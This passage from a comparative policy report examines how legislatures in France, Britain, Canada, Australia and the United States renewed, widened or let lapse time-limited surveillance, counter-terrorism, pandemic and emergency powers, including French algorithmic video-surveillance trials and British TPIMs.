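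The same difficulty would arise if French officials claimed the AI Act's exemption for this use, but they may not need it. The delegation describes the algorithm as a finite series of instructions based on the services' experience, and the AI Act does not generally apply to software that only follows rules written by people. A later version that learned its own patterns would raise the question of whether the exemption applies.

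### AI cameras for the Olympics

The Olympics law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse images from street cameras and drones in real time at sporting, leisure and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The software looks for situations listed in a government decree, such as an abandoned bag, a fire, a dangerously dense crowd or a person entering a closed area, and alerts an operator, who decides what to do. The law forbids face recognition and other biometric identification, so the AI Act's restrictions on police use of live face recognition do not apply.

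The Constitutional Council upheld the trial in May 2023, on condition that the prefect, the state's local representative, ends an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it disappear. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025, almost seven months after the Paralympics closed, and the police used it well beyond the Games. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches among the events officials judged to be at risk. The group campaigns against the technology, but it links its examples to official orders and press reports.

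### What the evaluations found

The 2023 law required an evaluation, and a committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a former senior member of the Conseil d'État, delivered it in January 2025. The committee compared the software's performance across kinds of event and assessed how useful the alerts were to the police and to rail and metro staff. It found that results varied widely with the operator and the setting. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas or moving in the wrong direction. It had more trouble with dense crowds, and it raised many false alarms about abandoned objects.

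This pattern is plausible for technical reasons. Software only has to detect that a person has crossed a line on the image to flag an intrusion, but to flag an abandoned bag it must distinguish the bag from benches, signs and cleaning equipment, and determine that its owner has left.

Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the same results. The Socialist deputies Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°CL318*, cited the evaluation as a reason to end the trial. According to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the rapporteur on a later bill said that everyone involved had found the preparation time too short, and that this had affected the choice of software and its settings. The rapporteur thought the evaluations allowed no definite conclusion and that the trial should continue so that Parliament could learn what the technology could do.

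The rapporteur's point about time is reasonable. Operators had about a year to buy, install and tune the software, and a weak first result does not prove that a later version would fail. But the argument can justify any extension, because it gives Parliament a reason to keep testing even if the software does not work. If it does work, Parliament has a reason to make it permanent. The 2023 law set no minimum performance that the software had to meet for the trial to continue.

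### The extension that the Council struck down

The government added an extension of the video trial to a transport safety bill already before Parliament rather than wait for a new security bill. The trial expired on 31 March 2025, before the Council had ruled on the bill. On 24 April the Council struck down the extension because French law requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and this one had none. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited this ruling a few weeks later when it asked the Council to strike down parts of the drug trafficking law.

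The ruling concerned only procedure, so the government could propose the same extension in a more suitable bill. It chose the bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France will host in the Alps. According to the rapporteur's report for the Assemblée nationale, Article 35 of that bill extended the trial to 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games used to justify the extension. The rapporteur acknowledged this mismatch in committee.

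The committee examined the bill in the parliamentary session that began in October 2025, so the trial lacked a legal basis for at least six months. This gap mattered more than the one-day lapse of the PATRIOT Act powers in 2015, because French law had no transition clause like the one that keeps Section 702 collection going. Mayors could not continue under general camera law either. In *Nice*, a case about cameras at school entrances, the Conseil d'État ruled that French law lets cities film public places but does not let them systematically analyse the images with algorithms. Doing so requires a specific statute.

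Legal limits on algorithmic surveillance work only where somebody enforces them. Shops across France use software that analyses customers' movements for signs of theft, including products from the French company Veesion. La Quadrature du Net reports that the software remains widespread although the Conseil d'État and the data protection authority have both found it unlawful.

### The RIPOST law of 2026

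Soon after Parliament revived the video trial, the government asked to extend it again through a public order law known as RIPOST, which also increases penalties for illegal raves and street racing. The Senate debated the video article on 20 May 2026, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant* (2026). In June the Assembly's law committee adopted a Socialist amendment deleting the article. The full Assembly restored it by adopting a government amendment of 2 July, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026).

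The amendment kept the trial's two purposes, preventing terrorism and serious violence, but covered many more situations. The trial had covered only sporting, leisure and cultural events. The amendment added other events, such as an international summit, and buildings and public places that are permanently at risk or become so in exceptional circumstances. The government gave a tourist site as an example. The interior minister decides which buildings and places to list.

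The government said wider use would test the technology in more varied and more frequent situations, allowing a better evaluation. Two senators, the conservative Françoise Dumont and the Socialist Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, had recommended wider use after an inquiry into the Olympics law. The expansion therefore had support beyond the government's camp, although Socialist deputies opposed the article in the Assembly.

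The July amendment also lengthened authorisations. Under the Olympics law, a prefect could authorise analysis for one month at a time, renewable. The amendment allowed up to three months in exceptional circumstances, also renewable, and for permanently exposed places it allowed analysis for as long as the cameras had a permit. La Quadrature du Net says the enacted law allows three months, renewable for as long as the threat persists, and expects near-permanent use in practice. This seems realistic even if the prefect follows the Council's 2023 condition, because a threat to a railway station or a cathedral seldom has a clear end.

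RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August. Under Article 50, the video trial now runs until 31 December 2030. La Quadrature du Net noted in September that the interior minister had not yet published the list of buildings, and that it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue. If the trial continued without the committee, it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary power.

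Not every attempt to widen algorithmic surveillance has succeeded. Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, wanted to legalise the software used in shops. The Assemblée nationale had already passed a separate bill at first reading to allow a trial against theft until the end of 2027. When that bill stalled, Midy tried to add its content to RIPOST, but negotiators from the two houses removed it. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) would make video analysis generally available. It reached the Senate in May and went to committee.

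RIPOST also extended automated analysis to records from number-plate cameras. Police may keep these records for a year, and the intelligence services may run algorithms on the movements they show.

### Seven expiry decisions and no permanent lapse

The table applies the counting rules to the French powers. The December 2020 extensions count as part of the July 2021 decisions because they were meant to give Parliament time for a delayed debate. The 2027 and 2028 dates count even though Parliament acted early, because neither will now come up for a decision. The state of emergency extensions count as one decision; counting them separately would add five renewals.

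| Power | Expiry date | What Parliament did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | 1 November 2017 | Kept four of them, in milder form, in ordinary law | Renewed narrower |
| Successor powers | 31 December 2020 | Added seven months, then removed the end date | Made permanent |
| Algorithm, terrorism | 31 December 2018 | Added two years | Renewed unchanged |
| Algorithm, terrorism | 31 December 2020 | Added a year, then removed the end date | Made permanent |
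| Algorithm, interference and defence | 1 July 2028 | Added a year and organised crime | Renewed wider |
| Video analysis | 31 March 2025 | Let it lapse, then revived it until the end of 2027 | Renewed unchanged |
| Video analysis | 31 December 2027 | Added three years and many more places | Renewed wider |

None of these powers ended for good, whereas three PATRIOT Act powers lapsed in the United States. Timing explains part of the difference. American renewal bills came up close to the deadline, which gave opponents leverage because the power would end without an agreement. The French government renewed the algorithm's trial purposes 22 months early and the video trial 16 months early. If the Assembly had refused, both would have continued until their existing deadlines, and the government could have tried again in the next security bill.

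The French government also has more control over what Parliament votes on than an American president has over Congress. In July it put the deleted video article back into the bill, which a president could not do with a House bill. Opponents in the Assembly won in committee but lost on the floor.

Judges blocked surveillance powers more effectively than expiry dates did, but only temporarily. The Constitutional Council stopped the copying of computer data in 2016, and the video extension and the wider algorithm in 2025. Parliament restored the copying power within five months, the video extension in its next suitable bill and the wider algorithm within 14 months. It tightened the conditions on copying and the algorithm but not on the video extension, where the ruling had given legislators no reason to change the content.

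La Quadrature du Net sees a "strategy of small steps" in this history, in which each trial accustoms the public to the technology and avoids a full debate on whether to allow it. The sequence fits both that description and Higgs's argument that people come to accept controls they have lived under. It does not prove a plan, because ministers could have taken the same steps if they sincerely believed that the software needed more testing. The Senate inquiry's support for wider trials suggests that some legislators did believe this. Either way, trial status made each extension easier to defend, because the government could present it as a way to learn more rather than a final decision.

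Authorization for the algorithm's trial purposes next expires on 1 July 2029, six months before this forecast closes. The video trial runs until the end of 2030, after the forecast closes. A new president will take office in May 2027. If Parliament acts as it has in the past, it will decide whether to extend the algorithm's trial purposes well before the 2029 deadline, perhaps before the government's report on the algorithm is due.

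## Terrorism powers in Britain, Canada and Australia

After September 2001, Britain, Canada and Australia adopted powers to detain, question or restrict terrorism suspects without charging them, and set expiry dates for many of these powers. Their parliaments usually renewed them, in Britain often after very short debates. Two British powers ended only because new ones replaced them. On four occasions a parliament let a power end without replacing it.

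### Detention without trial in Britain

The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, which Parliament passed in December 2001, let the home secretary detain foreigners suspected of international terrorism whom the government could not deport. European human rights law forbids sending people to a country where they would face torture, so some detainees had no prospect of release unless another country would take them. To hold them, Britain formally suspended part of the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may do this only in a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

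The detention power was to expire after 15 months, and ministers could then extend it for a year at a time with Parliament's approval. The rest of the act had a weaker safeguard. A committee of seven senior public figures had to review it within two years, and any section the committee named would expire six months later unless both houses debated it. According to Forcese (2008), in *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, a study for a Canadian think tank, the committee reported in 2003. It called for the repeal of the detention power and named the whole act so that Parliament would treat it as emergency law and reconsider it. The government defended the act, and both houses debated it early in 2004. The debates were enough to keep the act in force, so the sunset clause was little more than a review clause.

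Parliament renewed the detention power in March 2004. That December the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against it by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted the government's view that there was an emergency. But the government conceded that some British citizens posed a similar threat, and it was not imprisoning them. The judges reasoned that if the government could manage British suspects without prison, imprisoning foreign suspects was discriminatory and not strictly required.

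The ruling freed nobody, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. But the power was due to expire in March 2005, and ministers chose to replace it rather than ask Parliament to renew a law that the highest court had condemned. A court ruling and an expiry date together had a similar effect on Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act ten years later.

### Control orders and their successor

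The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 let the home secretary place a suspect under a control order. The order could confine someone to their home for most of the day, require an electronic tag, ban internet use and restrict visitors. Breaking it was a crime. Control orders were less severe than prison, but they covered more people than the detention power did because they applied to British citizens as well as foreigners.

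Members of the Lords wanted an end date and held out through a sitting of more than 30 hours, but settled for a yearly vote and a promise that Parliament could revisit the law. Parliament then renewed control orders every year from 2006 to 2010 without changing them. Judges did more to limit them, ruling in 2007 that an 18-hour curfew amounted to a deprivation of liberty and in 2009 that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to answer them.

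The coalition government that took office in 2010 extended control orders for the last time in March 2011, until the end of that year, and replaced them with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs). These had a two-year limit, replaced long curfews with a requirement to stay overnight at a set address, and ended the power to move suspects to another town. The home secretary also had to reasonably believe, rather than just suspect, that the person was involved in terrorism.

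TPIMs have since moved back towards control orders. In 2015 Parliament restored the power to relocate suspects, while requiring stronger evidence. In April 2021 it lowered the standard of evidence and raised the maximum length of a TPIM from two years to five. Parliament made neither change at an expiry date. The TPIM powers expire every five years unless renewed, and the renewal orders change only the expiry date. A tally of expiry decisions would therefore count TPIMs as renewed unchanged, although they became considerably tougher between renewals.

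The *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021* (2021) kept the powers in force until the end of 13 December 2026. In October 2026 the government sought another extension. The Lords committee that screens such orders gave the draft only a short information paragraph, while drawing the House's special attention to other measures, including a database of privately rented homes (House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026)). The final order appeared on 27 November, so the powers will continue without a gap. The law allows an extension of at most five years, so the next decision must come by December 2031.

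Only two TPIM notices were in force on 30 November 2025, according to the ministerial statement *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* (UK Parliament, 2026). But the National Security Act 2023 created similar measures, in force since December 2023, for people suspected of working for hostile states. Ministers had not imposed any by February 2026, according to *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (Home Office, 2026). Parliament has therefore widened the original power by copying it, and a vote on whether the original expires does not affect the copy.

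### The limit that fell back to 14 days

One British terrorism power ended and was not replaced. The Terrorism Act 2006 let police hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days before charge, twice the previous limit. The government had asked for 90 days. The extra 14 days needed Parliament's approval every year, which it gave in 2007, 2008 and 2009.

In July 2010 the new coalition government asked to extend the 28-day detention limit for only six months while it reviewed counter-terrorism law, and in January 2011 it let the limit fall back to 14 days. Police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007. The government also drafted emergency bills that Parliament could pass to restore the 28-day limit if a crisis required it.

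### Four speakers, 13 MPs and 32 minutes

Ministers renew these British powers by order, a legal instrument that each house of Parliament can approve or reject but not amend. An MP who wanted shorter curfews could vote only to keep control orders as they were or to end them. This probably explains most of the unchanged renewals. American renewals came in bills that Congress could rewrite, and their outcomes varied more.

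Britain's Parliament has given renewals of these powers little debate. In 2003 four members of the House of Lords spoke on renewing detention without trial, and one was the minister proposing it, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, a post from a research project on reviewing counter-terrorism law. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, in 2006. Parliamentary procedure often limits such debates to 90 minutes, but in 2016 the Commons committee considering a five-year extension of terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) finished in 32. The full House approved the extension on 31 October without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016), a blog post by specialists in the study of legislatures.

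Members also complained that they had too little information. Richard Arkless, a new Scottish National Party MP, said in 2016 that he had expected to hear how TPIMs had worked over the previous five years, but had not. In the 2009 debate on 28-day detention, Baroness Neville-Jones declined to support a change, apparently a return to 14 days, after a discussion "uninformed about the current terrorist threat". The lack of information therefore favoured renewal. Neville-Jones was security minister when the limit did fall in 2011.

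The Birmingham project picked these cases to illustrate a problem, so they may not be typical. Low attendance can also mean that the main parties agree, and some scrutiny happens outside the chamber. Britain has an independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, a lawyer with access to secret material. The reviewer's latest report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026), covers TPIMs. It came out in April, six months before the draft order reached the Lords committee, so members could consult a recent expert account of the power.

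### Canada's 2007 vote

Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 introduced two powers foreign to its criminal law. The first, the investigative hearing, let a judge order someone to answer questions about a terrorism offence. The witness could not refuse on the grounds of self-incrimination, but prosecutors could use the answers, or evidence derived from them, against the witness only in a perjury case.

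The second was preventive arrest. Police could hold a person for about 72 hours if they believed that an attack was coming and suspected that detaining that person was necessary to prevent it. A judge could then impose conditions, such as limits on movement, for up to a year. Someone who refused them could go to prison.

Both powers were to end in early 2007 unless each house passed a resolution extending them. By then the authorities had not used either one. The Supreme Court had upheld investigative hearings in 2004, and majorities on the review committees in both houses recommended renewal. On 27 February 2007 the House of Commons nevertheless rejected the extension by 159 votes to 124, and the powers expired.

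The Conservatives led a minority government. Liberals voted against renewal even though their party had created the powers and some of its MPs still supported them. Conservatives portrayed opponents as soft on terrorism and in at least one case attacked an MP's integrity. Supporters also warned that losing the hearings would damage the inquiry into the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight. Forcese points out that hardly anyone discussed a compromise the Commons committee had already proposed, which was to limit the hearings to future attacks. Members could not have added that limit to the resolution anyway, because they could not amend it.

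The official review of the act had little influence on the vote. The review was due to finish by the end of 2005, but an election interrupted it, and the final reports came out in February and March 2007. Only two of the five MPs behind the Commons majority report had sat on the committee throughout.

Losing preventive arrest limited the police less than had been argued. They could still ask a judge for a terrorism peace bond, an older order that imposes similar conditions, and could detain the suspect under a warrant while the judge decided.

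### The Canadian powers return

Several later bills to revive the two powers failed. One passed the Commons on 24 April 2013 by 183 votes to 93, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after Canadian police announced arrests over a plot to derail a passenger train. The government had introduced the bill more than a year earlier, so these events affected its timing more than its content. The bill gave the powers a new end date of 2018.

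In 2015, after two soldiers died in separate attacks, Canada's Parliament made preventive arrest easier. Police had needed to believe that an attack would happen and suspect that the arrest was necessary to prevent it. The new law required them only to believe that an attack might happen and suspect that the arrest was likely to help prevent it. They could hold someone for up to seven days.

A Liberal government reversed part of this. Its June 2019 law repealed investigative hearings and restored necessity as the test for preventive arrest, but kept the lower threshold for the attack itself. Preventive arrest therefore still reached further than in 2001, which is close to the pattern Higgs described, although the power had lapsed for six years in between. The same law set another five-year limit, so preventive arrest next came up for decision in late 2024, after the period counted below.

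### Australia's repeated extensions

In March 2002 the Australian government proposed to let the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, detain people for questioning, including children as young as ten. ASIO could have renewed the detention every two days without limit. After more than a year of argument, Parliament passed a milder version in June 2003. It let ASIO obtain a warrant to question someone who might have useful information about terrorism, whether or not they were a suspect, or a warrant to both question them and detain them for up to seven days.

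The opposition Labor Party supported the law on condition that it expired after three years. Its leader, Simon Crean, called this a "test run". But in 2006 Parliament re-enacted the powers for ten years, although its own intelligence committee had recommended five (Blackbourn and McGarrity 2016, *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*).

In 2012 Bret Walker, the first Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews such laws, reported that the questioning power was effective and well safeguarded, but that "no scenario, hypothetical or real" had shown a need for the detention power. By 2016 Parliament had adopted three of his nine recommendations on questioning. Two of these strengthened the power. The third, the only one adopted of the six that would have constrained it, ended officers' authority to kill someone who was evading custody if there was no other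 way to detain them.

Australia had also introduced control orders and preventive detention in 2005, after the London bombings, and set them to expire after ten years. Federal preventive detention allows police to hold someone for up to 48 hours to stop an attack or preserve evidence. State laws allow longer detention and have their own end dates. For example, under its statute as it stood in 2024, New South Wales was to stop making such orders after 16 December 2026 (AustLII's *Terrorism (Police Powers) Act 2002* (2002)).

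In 2014, as Australians left to fight in Syria and Iraq, Parliament extended all of the federal powers to September 2018, long before they were due to expire. It also broadened the grounds for control orders and dropped a rule that ASIO could seek a questioning warrant only as a last resort. In 2018 Parliament extended the control order and preventive detention powers by three years. Shorter extensions followed, then one in 2023 that ran to 7 December 2026 and tightened the rules on which judges could issue the orders.

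### The Australian power that ended

Parliament repealed ASIO's detention warrants in December 2020, after 17 years in which ASIO had never sought one. Walker and the next monitor, Roger Gyles, had both advised repeal, and Parliament's intelligence committee later did the same. By then ASIO itself could give no convincing reason to keep the warrants.

The law that ended a power ASIO had never used also widened the questioning power it wanted. ASIO could now question people about espionage and foreign interference as well as terrorism, and the minimum age for questioning fell from 16 to 14. Police could also apprehend people to bring them in for questioning.

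The new questioning power was due to expire in September 2025. That year Parliament extended it by 18 months, to March 2027, while the government put forward another bill that would remove the end date. The extension counts as a stopgap, so it isn't in the table.

### Lapse and replacement

A power has been replaced if it ends but a new law serves the same purpose by other means. Britain ended detention without trial in 2005 and control orders in 2011, but each time a new law let it keep restricting suspects it could not prosecute. A list of expired statutes would wrongly suggest that Britain had twice given up such restrictions. France similarly moved parts of its state of emergency into ordinary law.

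The table compares successor powers by reach, so control orders count as wider than detention: they also covered British citizens. Compared by severity, they would count as narrower, since a curfew is less severe than imprisonment.

| Power | Expiry date | What Parliament did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: detention of foreign suspects | 2003 and 2004 | Added a year each time | Renewed unchanged, twice |
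| Britain: detention of foreign suspects | March 2005 | Replaced it with control orders | Renewed wider |
| Britain: control orders | Yearly, 2006 to 2010 | Added a year each time | Renewed unchanged, five times |
| Britain: control orders | March 2011 | A stopgap, then TPIMs | Renewed narrower |
| Britain: 28-day detention | Yearly, 2007 to 2009 | Added a year each time | Renewed unchanged, three times |
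| Britain: 28-day detention | July 2010 | A stopgap, then no renewal | Lapsed |
| Britain: TPIMs | 2016, 2021 and 2026 | Extended for up to five years each time | Renewed unchanged, three times |
| Canada: hearings and preventive arrest | Early 2007 | Rejected renewal | Both lapsed |
| Canada: hearings and preventive arrest | 2018 | Passed a new law in 2019 | Hearings lapsed; preventive arrest renewed narrower |
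| Australia: ASIO questioning and detention | 2006 | Added ten years | Both renewed unchanged |
| Australia: ASIO questioning and detention | 2016 | Extended both early, in 2014 | Questioning renewed wider; detention unchanged |
| Australia: ASIO questioning and detention | 2018 | Stopgaps, then a new law in 2020 | Questioning renewed wider; detention lapsed |
| Australia: control orders and preventive detention | 2015 | Extended both early, in 2014 | Control orders renewed wider; preventive detention largely unchanged |
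| Australia: control orders and preventive detention | 2018 | Added three years | Both renewed unchanged |
| Australia: control orders and preventive detention | 2021 | Stopgaps, then three years in 2023 | Both renewed narrower |

Powers were replaced by a successor twice, both times in Britain, and lapsed four times: once in Britain, twice in Canada and once in Australia. The first Canadian lapse is open to dispute because the powers came back. It counts here because Canada went without them for six years and a different Parliament restored them, whereas the gap before Section 702 replaced the Protect America Act lasted only five months.

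The 13 unchanged British renewals are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten were yearly votes on three powers, and members rarely reopened a question they had settled a year earlier. If Parliament had required control orders to be renewed every five years, the same history would have produced one renewal instead of five.

The authorities had made little or no recent use of the powers that lapsed. These powers were easy to give up because no agency had to change how it worked. But disuse alone was not enough, since ASIO's detention warrants survived two expiry dates even though no one had sought one.

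### What the end dates achieved

Blackbourn and McGarrity, two specialists in terrorism law, think that the Australian sunset clause did harm. They call it a "spoonful of sugar" that made the questioning and detention powers palatable to the opposition without ensuring that anyone would reconsider them. The 2014 law extended the powers before the review that was supposed to inform the decision had taken place. It also ordered a second monitor's review and another committee inquiry, although Walker had covered the same ground two years earlier. With several reports to choose from, they argue, Parliament can rely on whichever suits the major parties. Berman similarly argues that sunset clauses entrench the powers they are meant to limit.

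Supporters can answer that renewal is not evidence of failure. PSA Parliaments points out that TPIMs may be useful, and that the home secretary had imposed six new ones in the three months before the October 2016 vote. That is a fair point, although a government would most want to show that it needed the power in those months. Ministers still defend such powers in general terms. In the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026), Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cites a "severe" threat level and says disruptive powers bring tangible results. But the examples in the foreword are the removal of online propaganda and action against terrorist financing, not TPIMs.

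Canada is stronger evidence that end dates work. Without one, the minority government could have kept both powers in 2007 by doing nothing, and the opposition would have had to pass a repeal bill in both houses. Because the powers had an end date, the government needed a majority to keep them, and it didn't have one. The clause worked by changing which side had to win a vote rather than by improving the debate, which was poor.

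Forcese would remedy poor debates with a review before each vote by an independent expert whom politicians would find hard to ignore. Australia created such a post in 2010, but the government ignored much of what its first holder, Walker, recommended. Still, the reviews left a record that the detention warrants had no use, and the repeated expiry dates obliged the government to answer it. Walker's advice on the warrants became law eight years after he gave it.

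## Pandemic powers, national emergencies and war authorisations

Most of the terrorism powers in Britain, Canada and Australia needed a parliamentary vote to continue past their end dates. Other emergency powers have different rules for expiry. Most powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 were set to expire after two years, but ministers could extend them. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which does not require a vote in Congress. The authorisations to use military force that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002 had no end date.

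Most of the British pandemic powers ended on time or early, whereas US presidents have renewed one national emergency since 1979 and the 2001 war authorisation is still law. The crises differed as well as the rules on expiry, so it is harder to tell which mattered more.

### Two years for the Coronavirus Act

The UK's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020. It let recently retired nurses and social workers return to practice, let courts hold more hearings by video and gave ministers power to close schools and ports. Ministers could end a power early, suspend and later revive it, or extend it by up to six months at a time. Every six months, the government had to ask the House of Commons to agree that the temporary provisions "should not yet expire", as the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal* explains. The motion covered all the provisions at once, so MPs could not vote against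 a single power.

Ministers ended 20 provisions of the Coronavirus Act 2020 early, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022). They dropped changes to mental health law in England in December 2020, 12 more provisions in July 2021 and another seven that December. In February 2022 a health minister told Parliament that another 20 remained, and that 16 would expire in March and four would move into permanent law (Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, 2022). Ministers eventually extended five, because Northern Ireland asked to keep a rule on sick pay for six more months. The last temporary provisions expired on 24 September 2022.

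| Decision | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 vote | The Commons kept all the temporary provisions | Renewed unchanged |
| March 2021 vote | The Commons renewed the act; ministers dropped 12 provisions | Renewed narrower |
| October 2021 vote | The Commons renewed the act; ministers dropped seven more | Renewed narrower |
| March 2022 deadline: most remaining provisions | They ended then, or in September after a short extension | Lapsed |
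| March 2022 deadline: inquests without juries | Parliament copied the rule into a new law for two years | Renewed unchanged |
| March 2022 deadline: video hearings | Parliament copied the powers into permanent law | Made permanent |

The two measures that survived, remote court hearings and COVID-19 inquests without juries, had become useful for reasons other than controlling infection. By June 2022 courts were holding about 7,000 remote hearings a week and had a backlog to clear. Coroners would normally have needed a jury for any death they suspected COVID-19 had caused, which the government estimated would have meant 25,000 extra jury inquests. Officials wanted to keep what made their ordinary work easier, as Australia's security service had wanted to keep its questioning power.

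Two provisions of the Coronavirus Act concerned security. One lengthened the time limits for urgent surveillance warrants, and the other let the authorities keep some fingerprints and DNA profiles for longer. Both ended in 2021, but Parliament was poorly informed about the DNA power. On 22 March the government reported that it was ending the power, and three days later MPs welcomed this as they renewed the act. On 19 April, while MPs were away, the government posted a correction saying that one of the two regulations made under the power would stay in force (the COVID-19 Review Observatory's *October 2021 CVRO Briefing on Six Month Review of the Coronavirus Act*, 2021).

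The act's record also makes Britain's retreat from emergency powers look more complete than it was. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a 1984 public health law that has no end date, so they could do so again at any time. Some parts of the Coronavirus Act also never had an end date, though most of these deal with remaining administrative matters, such as the tax authority's power to recover overpaid support grants.

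The first Scottish coronavirus act was to last six months, with two possible extensions, and in April 2020 Prospect described the resulting 18 months as the absolute limit. But a legislature can replace a limit that it set itself. The Scottish powers ran until the end of September 2022, a year longer, according to the Scottish Government's *Coronavirus Acts* (2022). The government also planned to make permanent some of its powers under the UK act.

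We can't work out a worldwide rate for pandemic powers from these two legislatures. Counting expired pandemic laws wouldn't give us one either, because it would miss governments that relied on older permanent powers, as England's did.

### 47 American emergencies

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. A Senate committee had found four outdated ones still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and one that Harry Truman had declared (Little, History.com). The act ended all four and set a procedure for new ones. The president must name the statutory powers that a declaration will activate, and each emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

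The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. According to its status notes, 47 were clearly in force on 24 June, and the status of several more was unclear. The 47 were about 13 years old on average, and 12 were more than 20 years old. The oldest is the emergency President Jimmy Carter declared on 14 November 1979 to freeze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis.

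The average length of these emergencies is a poor guide to how long a sense of crisis lasts, because some are better described as foreign policy measures that presidents renew each year. Most of the 47 emergencies support sanctions, since a 1977 law lets presidents block foreign property and transactions only after they declare an emergency. A president who ended the emergency over Belarus, for example, would have to give up the sanctions that rest on it.

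Presidents can also use an existing emergency declaration for a new purpose. President Barack Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks in 2015, and President Joe Biden relied on it in October 2023 for part of an executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026, so it remains available if a president wants to regulate AI companies again without asking Congress.

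Officials have occasionally missed the annual deadline for renewing an emergency. One concerning Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House published the renewal notice late. Otherwise presidents seem to renew emergencies almost by habit. In 2014 Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency meant to protect Iraqi assets but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

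These renewals do not count as expiry decisions here, because no legislature has to act.

### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress cannot cancel executive action in this way. A resolution ending an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. Soren Dayton of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued in testimony to the House in 2023 that the ruling broke the system Congress had designed.

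In 2019, for example, Trump declared a border emergency to pay for a wall that Congress had declined to fund. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency lasted until Biden ended it on taking office in January 2021. Trump reinstated it four years later.

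Congress has ended one of the 91 declarations, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution but had already planned to end the emergency a month later, so this is not an example of Congress overruling a president.

The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced in August 2026, would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). A majority in either house could therefore end an emergency by refusing to approve it. An earlier version passed a House committee in 2024 but went no further. Presidents have reason to resist the change, and Trump has more than most. According to Lawfare, he issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law in one year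 as any predecessor did in a whole presidency.

### From the September 11 attackers to ISIS

Vermeule found that the 2001 authorisation for use of military force was narrower than the White House had wanted. President George W. Bush had asked for authority to "deter and pre-empt" future terrorism in general. Congress instead allowed force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks and anyone who harboured them. Several members thought this limit was enough. Representative John Conyers added that Congress could later give the president more or less authority as needed.

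The limit did not hold because each president read the text more broadly. The text clearly covered al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks, and the Taliban, who sheltered it. The Bush, Obama and Trump administrations also claimed authority over al-Qaeda's "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the text, including groups such as al-Shabaab in Somalia and al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. In 2014 Obama applied the authorisation to ISIS, arguing that it had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, although the two groups were by then enemies. Most legal scholars who addressed the question rejected this reading, according to Lauenroth.

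By 2018 the executive branch had invoked the 2001 authorisation for the use of military force nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Niger, Cameroon, Libya and Lebanon, although its wording had not changed. Courts rarely review decisions about military strikes, so no judge corrected the executive's interpretation in the way a federal appeals court in New York did with bulk phone records.

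Congress could have passed a new authorisation in 2014, when the public supported strikes on ISIS, but its leaders decided against a vote. Under the existing authorisation, members could benefit from the campaign's popularity without taking responsibility if it failed.

### How Congress repealed the Iraq authorisation

The 2002 authorisation let the president use force to defend the country against the "continuing threat posed by Iraq" and to enforce UN resolutions on Iraq. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein the following spring, but the authorisation remained law. In 2014 the Obama administration cited it as a secondary basis for strikes on ISIS in Iraq. In January 2020 the Trump administration cited it for the strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general.

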